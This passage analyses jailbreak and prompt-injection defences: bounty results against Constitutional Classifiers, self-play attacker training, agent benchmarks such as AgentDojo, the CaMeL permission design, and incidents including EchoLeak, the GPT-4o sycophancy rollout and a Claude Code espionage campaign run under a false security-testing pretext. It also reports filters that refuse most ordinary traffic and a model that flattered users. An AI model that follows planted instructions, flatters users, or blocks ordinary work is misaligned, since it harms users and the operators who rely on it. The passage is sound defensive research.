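A model that refuses every prompt never helps anyone do harm, so an always-safe action exists. But if every useful setting fails on at least one prompt during the run, refusing everything is the only always-safe action. The regret bound still holds, but it compares the model with a useless one, as it did for the filter whose limit fell to 0 in a single round.

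A failure is likely over a long run of attacks. If a setting fails on one attack prompt in a thousand, independently each time, its chance of getting through 10,000 such prompts without a failure is about 1 in 22,000. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. This doesn't prove that every useful setting must fail, but a developer would be unwise to assume that one won't.

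Randomizing between settings does not help. If a random mix of settings uses a filter with probability w, and that filter lets through a harm of 1 in some round, the expected harm in that round is at least w. An always-safe mix therefore cannot include a filter that fails even once.

A fairer comparator might be a model that refuses only the prompts that led to harm. Such a model exists in hindsight, since one could list those prompts, but to include it the learner would need a separate setting for each prompt. With T different prompts and settings between 0 and 1, the diameter D of the action set is √T. Sinha and Vaze's regret bound of 2GD(√T + 1) is then more than 2T, which is useless because regret cannot exceed T here. The learner also can't apply what it learns about one prompt to the next. A useful guarantee needs an action set small enough that what the learner learns from one attack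 applies to others, but large enough to contain a useful model that never fails. Whether such a set exists for chat models is an open question.

The developer could instead tolerate a low rate of harm, such as one harmful answer in 10,000. Useful models could then serve as comparators, but they would only be average-safe, and Mannor and colleagues proved that no learner can match average-safe comparators in general.

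Experiments have also produced near-blanket refusal. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested an existing defence, LLM-LAT, on a small Llama model. It stopped nearly all harmful answers, so it would have ranked near the top in a test that counted only violations. But the share of harmless test prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. On a Qwen model, the share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

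### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are two filters around a model. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

The researchers first tested a prototype in a bounty programme with about 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer on a list of expected details. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met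 it on more than six.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and nobody can tell how much of its success came from refusing so often.

A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations measured, and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests on chemical weapons questions, attack success fell from 86% for the model alone to 4.4% with the filters.

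In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions on chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the work, 339 people took part, holding more than 300,000 chats and spending about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

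Anthropic deliberately left the filters unchanged that week, so only the attackers could learn. The test measured how long one fixed action would last, whereas an online learner could have responded to each success. The participants also had an advantage over real attackers, because an automatic grader checked whether each answer was detailed enough. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, so the organisers' record of harm was incomplete.

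In the earlier bounty programme, the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Their answers scored well but were probably much less useful than answers with those scores should be. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software fault that let some text through after a filter had flagged it. A proof about the filters themselves would not have covered either problem.

### A cheaper filter, and a single serious break

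*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 design with three newer ones. An "exchange classifier" judges each answer together with its prompt. The two-stage version uses a small classifier to screen all traffic and a larger one to check whatever looks suspicious. The production version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that takes almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

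In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the score of an unguarded model. Compute use is given relative to the 2025 design.

| Filter | Red-team attempts | Serious attacks found | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
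| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production filter refuses about 500 of every million ordinary requests, compared with 440,000 for the first prototype. The 2025 design in this comparison already refused only 730 per million, so most of the improvement came before 2026.

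The computing savings are large and clear, but the evidence that the production filter is harder to break is weak. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious attack. If it were no better than the 2025 design, they would have found 3.7 serious attacks on average in the same number of attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage version, they would have found one or none almost half the time. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but red-teamers build on earlier attempts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

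Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. A count of successful attacks therefore overstates the harm if it assumes that each one produces an answer as good as the unfiltered model would give.

### Retraining a filter after each new attack

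None of these filters learned from the attacks during its test. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to online learning. The researchers used six known families of attack and three language models, each with a filter that checked incoming prompts. The defender saw one successful attack from each family. Another language model made up to 1,000 attempts per family to write variations on that attack, and the researchers retrained the filter on these variations and on harmless prompts.

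Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks from the same families, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions that the filter had not seen. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. When the researchers retrained the filter on the observed attacks alone, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variations.

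This experiment meets two assumptions that deployed chat models often don't. The filter updates after an attack, and it learns which answers were harmful, because Peng and colleagues assume that someone can detect successful jailbreaks afterwards. But the adversary is oblivious. The researchers fixed the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker adapted to the retrained filter. They warn that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it. Such attackers would be strategic and might steer the filter.

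They also consider rapid response inadequate on its own if a single harmful answer can cause great damage. Theorems that guarantee only that total violation grows sublinearly have the same limitation.

### What a small success rate adds up to

Red-team results are usually success rates, while the theorems bound totals. A rate and a total can look equally good at one scale and very different at another.

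| Attack attempts | Violations at a fixed rate of 0.1% | Violations under a √T rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

To follow the √T rule, a system has to keep lowering the attackers' success rate. The rate at attempt t has to fall like 1/(2√t), which is 0.05% at the millionth attempt and 0.005% at the hundred-millionth. Retraining once is not enough, because violations would then grow in proportion to attempts until the next update. If an attack worked 24% of the time, a 240-fold reduction would leave a rate of 0.1%, and a 15-fold reduction would leave 1.6%. At 1.6%, a hundred million attempts would produce 1.6 million violations.

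The √T column leaves out constants, though, which matter a great deal. If slopes and diameter are 1 and each successful attack counts as a violation of 1, Sinha and Vaze's method has a proved bound of about 792,000 on total violation over a hundred million rounds. A filter with no proved bound that held attackers to a 0.1% success rate would allow 100,000, and its total would stay below Sinha and Vaze's bound until about ten billion rounds. That rate is hard to maintain, because a jailbreaker who finds an attack that works will use it again.

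### Training an attacker and a defender together

A developer can also do the learning before release, when failures harm nobody. In self-play training, an attacker learns to write prompts that break a defender while the defender learns to resist them. Liu and colleagues propose Self-RedTeam, a method in which one language model plays both roles.

They prove that the defender answers every prompt safely if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The proof again relies on refusal, which scores exactly zero, while harmful answers score below zero and safe ones score zero or more. The defender can always refuse, so its average score in equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt led to a harmful answer, the attacker could gain by sending only that prompt and pushing the average below zero, which is impossible in equilibrium.

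A defender that refuses everything also satisfies this theorem, because neither side can gain by changing if the attacker sends only requests for which refusal is the best answer. Satisfying the theorem therefore doesn't show that a model is useful. To discourage blanket refusal, Liu and colleagues drew half of the 26,000 starting prompts from harmless requests and rewarded the attacker when the defender refused one. With this reward, refusals no longer always score zero, so the theorem describes a simpler game than the one they used for training. They also acknowledge that training may not reach an exact equilibrium.

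For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, attack success on one set of adversarial prompts fell from 74.2% to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for a defender that trained only on fixed attacks. The model still answered about 96% of harmless test prompts. The gain was smaller against an automated attacker that plans over several turns of conversation, where attack success fell only from 76% to 66%.

OpenAI has since used self-play on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used about as much computing power to train an attacker as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent main models. They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a smaller trial, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender fixed a weakness and recovered when the attacker found another. An attacker that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow range of attacks,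 so the full training used many different defenders.

GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts in one difficult class of attacks, in which a message tries to override higher-priority instructions, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in more than this training, so self-play may not account for the whole improvement. At that rate of resistance, a million such attempts would still produce 41,000 successes for the attacker. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". They mainly studied hostile instructions, including those in web pages and files, and trained the attacker less on getting models to give forbidden information.

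If a defender reached an exact equilibrium, no prompt would work against it, so it could safely stop learning on release. One that has only come close still has weaknesses, and attackers can keep searching for them after its training ends.

### Lower bounds from red teams, upper bounds from proofs

The worst attack a red team finds gives a lower bound on how badly a system can fail. More searching can only raise this bound. If its assumptions hold, a theorem gives an upper bound that also covers attacks nobody has thought of.

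The lower bound can be far below the true value. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage filter. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

A series of failed attempts can put an upper bound on the success rate, but only for similar attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the 198,000 attempts on the production filter. If those attempts were independent, the chance of finding one would be below about 0.0015% per attempt, with 95% confidence. This limits how often similar red-teamers would discover such an attack, but not how often the attack would succeed once someone had found and shared it.

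Defences that pass fixed sets of test prompts often fail against attackers who tailor their attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that such attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

Some testers therefore measure how much effort it takes to break a system. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second. Such figures can go out of date when attackers get better tools. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

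For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what it would cost an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
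|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; more than $14,000 |

These estimates are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert knowledge raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI calls the result for the two strongest models "not a certificate of safety". The low prices are much firmer evidence than the high ones. A successful attack at $58 proves that someone can break the model for that amount. When a search fails at $14,000, we learn only that FAR.AI's own tools would probably need more.

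## Tests of agents that read hostile content

An agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to send email, move money or edit files. A jailbreaker has to talk to the model, but people can attack an agent without talking to it by putting text where it will read it. Such attacks succeeded at least once against every model in two large public competitions. Developers can train agents to resist planted text, which keeps them useful but doesn't guarantee that they will resist it. Developers can also restrict in advance what an agent may do, which does give a guarantee but prevents the agent from completing many tasks.

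### Instructions from a stranger

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will process during a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email that hides a request for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden request and may forward the messages as if the request came from the user. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues explain in *AgentDojo* (2024) that agents are vulnerable because a language model works directly on text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data.

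A model loses nothing of value by refusing a hostile user, because that user wants the harmful answer. When an outsider plants text in what an agent reads, the user still has an ordinary task, and an agent that refuses to open email is useless for it. The planted text can also change the apparent cost of an action, for instance by presenting a transfer to a thief as an overdue bill. The agent then acts on false information, like the robots with altered sensor readings. The same text can falsify the feedback, because the user counts the round as safe if the agent's final answer does not mention the transfer.

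### AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. Ordinary code then checks whether the attacker's goal was met, because a language model judge might also obey the planted text.

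In 2024, the models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even when nobody attacked. One generic attack succeeded against GPT-4o in about 48% of cases overall and in 92% of the Slack cases, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, which has more than 900 pairs of tasks and attacks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Attack success rates are now much lower. *ATrust* (2026) reports rates between 0.18% and 4.48% for its defence, across ten combinations of model and benchmark. Half of these use AgentDyn, a newer test that, according to *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks, plans that change during the task, and helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignores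 every instruction it finds in a file may do well on AgentDojo, but it would fail a task that requires following a setup guide in that file.

As with chat filters, low scores on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence about attackers who adapt.

### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, for prizes totalling $171,800. Each deployment had tools and rules, such as a rule that a medical assistant must not disclose another patient's records. About 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 violations. Attackers caused violations in every model and elicited every behaviour they targeted.

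The table gives success rates per user session, which are higher than the 3.4% of all attempts that succeeded.

| Type of violation | Hostile user | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All, including types tested only with hostile users | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Participants chose their own targets, so the two columns are not directly comparable, but the ninefold difference for prohibited actions is hard to explain by choice of target alone. The organisers also found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. When they replayed the best attacks against 19 models, most models violated nearly every policy within 10 to 100 attempts.

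Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later competition that used only planted text and required the attacker to hide the result. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The harmful action is close to the agent's normal work, so a monitor that looks for unusual actions could easily miss it.

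In this test, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A guarantee of sublinear violation would require the success rate to fall over time, but nobody updated the models between attempts.

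Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single planted text, because participants saw the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while real attackers usually know less. But the bound holds only for attackers of similar skill. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement (2026), the company's automated attacker GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a replica of the test, while human red-teamers did so in 13%.

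Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a new three-week bounty programme that targets agents in software that companies ship.

### One attempt and two hundred

Recent system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, also give attackers' success rates after repeated attempts, because an attacker who can send one email can usually send many. The figures below come from Anthropic, VentureBeat's account of an earlier Anthropic card, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

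| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 |

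The tests differ, so the table does not measure progress from one model to the next. On the newer benchmark, the best model from another developer reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

Attempts are not independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had the same 17.8% chance of succeeding, about 95% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts. After 200 attempts, only 78.6% had succeeded, or 57.1% with safeguards, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed.

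The newer benchmark replays 1,804 attacks from earlier competitions. For a harder test, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. Shade makes 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1 with and without probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Test | Success without probes | Scenarios broken | Success with probes | Scenarios broken |
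|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they fully protected only two scenarios. They would therefore help a great deal against an attacker who can try once but very little against one with 200 tries.

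The stronger attacker succeeded only against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter against cybersecurity misuse had sent about 64% of the requests to that model instead of Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter did not choose requests at random, so the two groups may differ in difficulty, but rerouting requests to the older model seems to have made users more vulnerable to these attacks.

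OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also failed less often against hostile users than against planted text. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, it failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks in August 2026, but on 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's indirect tests. Two other versions of the model failed on 2.94% and 3.32%. These are rates per attempt in a test, so they do not give the chance that an attacker will break into a particular product.

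### Training against a stronger attacker

By December 2025, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to find attacks on a browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). GPT-Red is a much larger version of the same approach. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack. The defending model earns a reward for resisting the attack and for completing the user's original task, so it cannot do well by ignoring all email.

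OpenAI has trained every main model since GPT-5.3 using increasingly strong attackers of this kind. One class of direct attack that GPT-Red's predecessor discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of normal capabilities and no increase in improper refusals. This is a major advantage, because almost every other strong defence in these tests makes the agent less useful.

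The 0.05% failure rate was measured against GPT-Red, which also supplied the attacks for training, so a different attacker may find weaknesses that GPT-Red never tested. Practice in a simulation can also carry over well to a real system. After practising on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the machine order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

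During training, the developer can check what happened in each simulated round, so the reported cost is close to the true one, and the model updates on it. The theorems require both accurate cost reports and updates, and these conditions usually fail after release. The theorems also require convexity, which fails even in training, so they don't guarantee a bound on regret. After release, violations can again grow in proportion to the number of attacks.

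### Choosing permissions before reading

The other defence is to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what can happen when it does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that defences inside the model are unlikely to be dependable against powerful adversaries.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple defence in 2024. Before reading anything untrusted, the agent chose the tools it would need and lost access to the rest. An agent that only has to summarise email then cannot send any. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. The defence fails when the agent cannot determine in advance which tools it will need, or when the permitted tools are enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases.

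CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich (2025), controls individual pieces of data as well as tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CaMeLoT*, which extends the design. It has four parts:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted content. It writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and extracts values from it, such as a date or an account number. It has no tools.
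3. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

### Paying a bill that arrives by email

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill that came by email. The privileged model plans to find the email, extract the account number and the amount, and send the money. If the email also contains a planted request to forward the user's bank statements, the agent does not forward them, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one or call a tool.

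A false account number is more dangerous, because it fits into the plan. The quarantined model extracts it as it would a genuine one, and the next step would pay the attacker. Separating the two models does not prevent this, so CaMeL needs the labels. Nikolaou and colleagues give a strict rule that neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from an untrusted source. The rule prevents the theft, but it also blocks payment of the genuine bill, whose details came from the same email.

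An operator could use a looser rule that allows payments of up to £200 to payees the user has already saved. The table compares the two rules for an invented bill of £80.

| What the email contains | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine bill from a saved payee | Blocked | Paid |
| Genuine bill from a new supplier | Blocked | Blocked |
| Genuine bill from a saved payee, plus a request to forward statements | Bill blocked, nothing forwarded | Bill paid, nothing forwarded |
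| Bill with the attacker's account number | Blocked | Blocked |
| Bill from a saved payee, raised from £80 to £190 | Blocked | £190 paid |

The agent could also ask the user to confirm each payment. That would let the agent pay genuine bills, but the protection would then depend on the user noticing a wrong digit in an account number.

The guarantee covers the plan. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), untrusted data can decide which branch of the plan the agent follows but cannot add a new branch. If the plan is to pay overdue bills immediately and schedule the others for later, an attacker can get a bill paid immediately by writing "overdue" on it. The paper extends this guarantee to systems in which one agent calls others.

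### Tasks lost

In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks in the original AgentDojo cases succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design completed 59 and let few attacks through. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on, about half as many as the paper's own agent. Both papers promote designs that compete with CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to the benchmark, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

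*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that another system with rules similar to CaMeL's also lost tasks, completing 15 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7. Some tasks require the agent to read an untrusted file and act on what it finds. A strict policy makes these impossible unless someone vouches for the contents.

Agents that control a screen are even harder to protect, because what they should click depends on what they see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an agent that writes its whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. With large commercial models, it kept up to 57% of normal performance. A hostile page could still influence which branch the agent took, even with additional defences.

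*ATrust* tries to recover lost tasks by widening the set of trusted information during the task. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, its agent completed tasks under attack at a rate 4.63 percentage points higher than an undefended agent. But an attacker can try to influence what is added to the trusted set, and the attack success rate was no longer zero but 0.37%.

### A safe set that the opponent cannot move

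The projection method learns its safe set from the constraints reported to it, so whoever controls those reports also controls the set. In CaMeL, the user's request and the operator's rules determine the permitted actions, and content the agent reads cannot add to them.

If the rules capture every harm, hard violation is therefore zero in every round. This holds against oblivious, reactive and strategic opponents, even if costs are not convex and the agent gets no feedback about harm. Under the theorems, a learner can achieve zero violation against an unrestricted adversary only if it already knows a safe action, and here the operator supplies that knowledge.

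Fixed rules do not improve with experience, so their regret keeps growing. CaMeL completed 30 fewer of the 97 tasks than *SecureClaw*'s design, and at that rate it would complete about 309,000 fewer in a million. A trained agent may complete those tasks but keeps failing at some rate when attacked.

The better choice depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack, 3.77% of attacks on a trained agent succeed, and that agent completes as many tasks as *SecureClaw*'s. In a million tasks, about four attacks would succeed. CaMeL would be the better choice only if each of these did more harm than leaving about 82,000 tasks undone. That is plausible for an agent with access to a company's bank account, but hardly for one that sorts newsletters. Strategic opponents will also attack vulnerable agents more often, so the attack rate is not constant.

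### Wrong permissions, and harm that breaks no rule

CaMeL's guarantee depends on the rules for what counts as trusted. It treats the user's request and the output of some tools as trusted, and someone has to choose those tools. If an operator marks a calendar as trusted although outsiders can send invitations to it, a false account number in an invitation also counts as trusted.

A policy also checks only one tool call at a time. Under the looser rule for bills, ten inflated bills of £190 would each pass the £200 limit, and the user would lose far more than £200 in total. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep a running total, much like the balance that measures budget violation. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL has no natural way to express rules about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every incident ticket it opens.

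Their extension checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. In the electricity bill example, it could detect that an account number from an email would reach the payment tool. It would then return the offending sequence of steps to the privileged model, which could try to repair the plan. The check treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe plans. It also cannot verify actual values, such as whether £190 is the right amount, so CaMeL still has to check those while the plan runs.

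An agent can cause harm using only permitted actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that in an ordinary sandbox, which restricts tools but not data, an agent that may send email can leak secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL's labels can prevent this if they correctly record who may read the data. They don't help in an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, in which a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one hotel's listing contains text that makes the model choose it. The quarantined model returns the name of a hotel, as the plan requires, and the user gets a bad recommendation. Only a model that resists the planted text would avoid this, so even an agent with strict permissions can benefit from training against attacks.

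## Reports from systems in public use

Reports from public use show real opponents and real harm, including failures that no tester had thought to look for. They are much less useful for estimating how often a system fails, because the developer, unlike the organisers of a red-team competition, usually doesn't know how many attempts people made or which ones succeeded.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversation, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. On 25 March, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research attributed the messages to a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked.

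It is unclear how much of Tay's behavior was learned. Some of its worst posts came from a command that made it repeat whatever a user typed, which requires no learning. But to the extent that Tay did learn from its users, the attackers supplied both the prompts and the data it updated on.

Lee wrote that Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users, and that about 40 million people were using its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce. This experience was a poor guide to Tay's first day, because developers can learn almost nothing about users who want a scandal from a low violation rate among users who want a pleasant chat. Tay's failures were at least public. Most chatbots now talk to one person at a time, and a user who wanted the harmful answer is unlikely to report it.

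### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

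Users give a thumbs-up when they like an answer, but people often like being agreed with, so ratings are a biased measure of whether the answer was good for them. There was no attacker, and users did not have to lie to produce this bias. Collecting more ratings would not have helped, because the bias does not average out. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval had the same problem.

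OpenAI's checks before launch missed the sycophancy, partly because one of them relied on the same signal, user feedback. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version liked it, judging by their ratings and usage. The automated tests also looked good, but none that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were the closest thing to an independent audit, but OpenAI launched anyway because the signals from users were positive.

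The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for four or five days. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but its longer account gives no estimate of how many answers did harm.

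A small trial can easily miss harm that matters at this scale. If the update had led one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous, that would be 5,000 people among 500 million users. A trial with 50,000 users would have had about a 60% chance of including no such case.

OpenAI admitted in the same statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. The promise is probably more valuable than the tests, since a sycophancy test covers only a failure OpenAI already knows about.

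### Planted instructions in working products

In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security, who named the flaw EchoLeak, had found that one email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email along with genuine material and follow the instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Outsiders cannot check this, and a lack of complaints would be weak evidence because the attack needed no action that a victim would remember.

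A month later, a real attacker got a prompt with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, the Q Developer extension. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, and Amazon replaced the release. An incident count would show no harm from this attack, even though only the attacker's error prevented it. The attacker had also changed the product itself, which even a design like CaMeL would have to trust.

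### Misuse that the developer catches

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. They told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and split the work into steps that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic detected the activity, banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and improved its misuse classifiers.

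In a later analysis, Anthropic gave this campaign its maximum risk score of 100. The attackers stood out for their scaffolding, the software around the model that linked the stages of the attack, rather than for the number of techniques they used. A filter that judges each request separately is badly suited to such an opponent, just as a £200 limit on each payment does not stop ten payments of £190.

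The same analysis covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This is one of the few totals available, but one attacker may have many accounts. It excludes accounts that Anthropic never noticed, and it does not measure how many harmful requests Claude answered or refused.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop lists some of the cases, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits. Anthropic writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report has about 37 pages on cyber operations and only four on scams and fraud, but these page counts don't show which is more common.

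Nearly all the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more powerful Fable and Mythos models appear in only one, a case of illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers. Fable and Mythos may have better safeguards, fewer attackers may have had access to them, or attackers may have used them without being noticed. The number of attempts against each model would help distinguish these explanations, but the published cases do not include it.

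Anthropic disrupted the activity in each case and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It can learn only from the misuse it detects, so its safeguards may improve against conspicuous attackers while quieter ones continue undetected.

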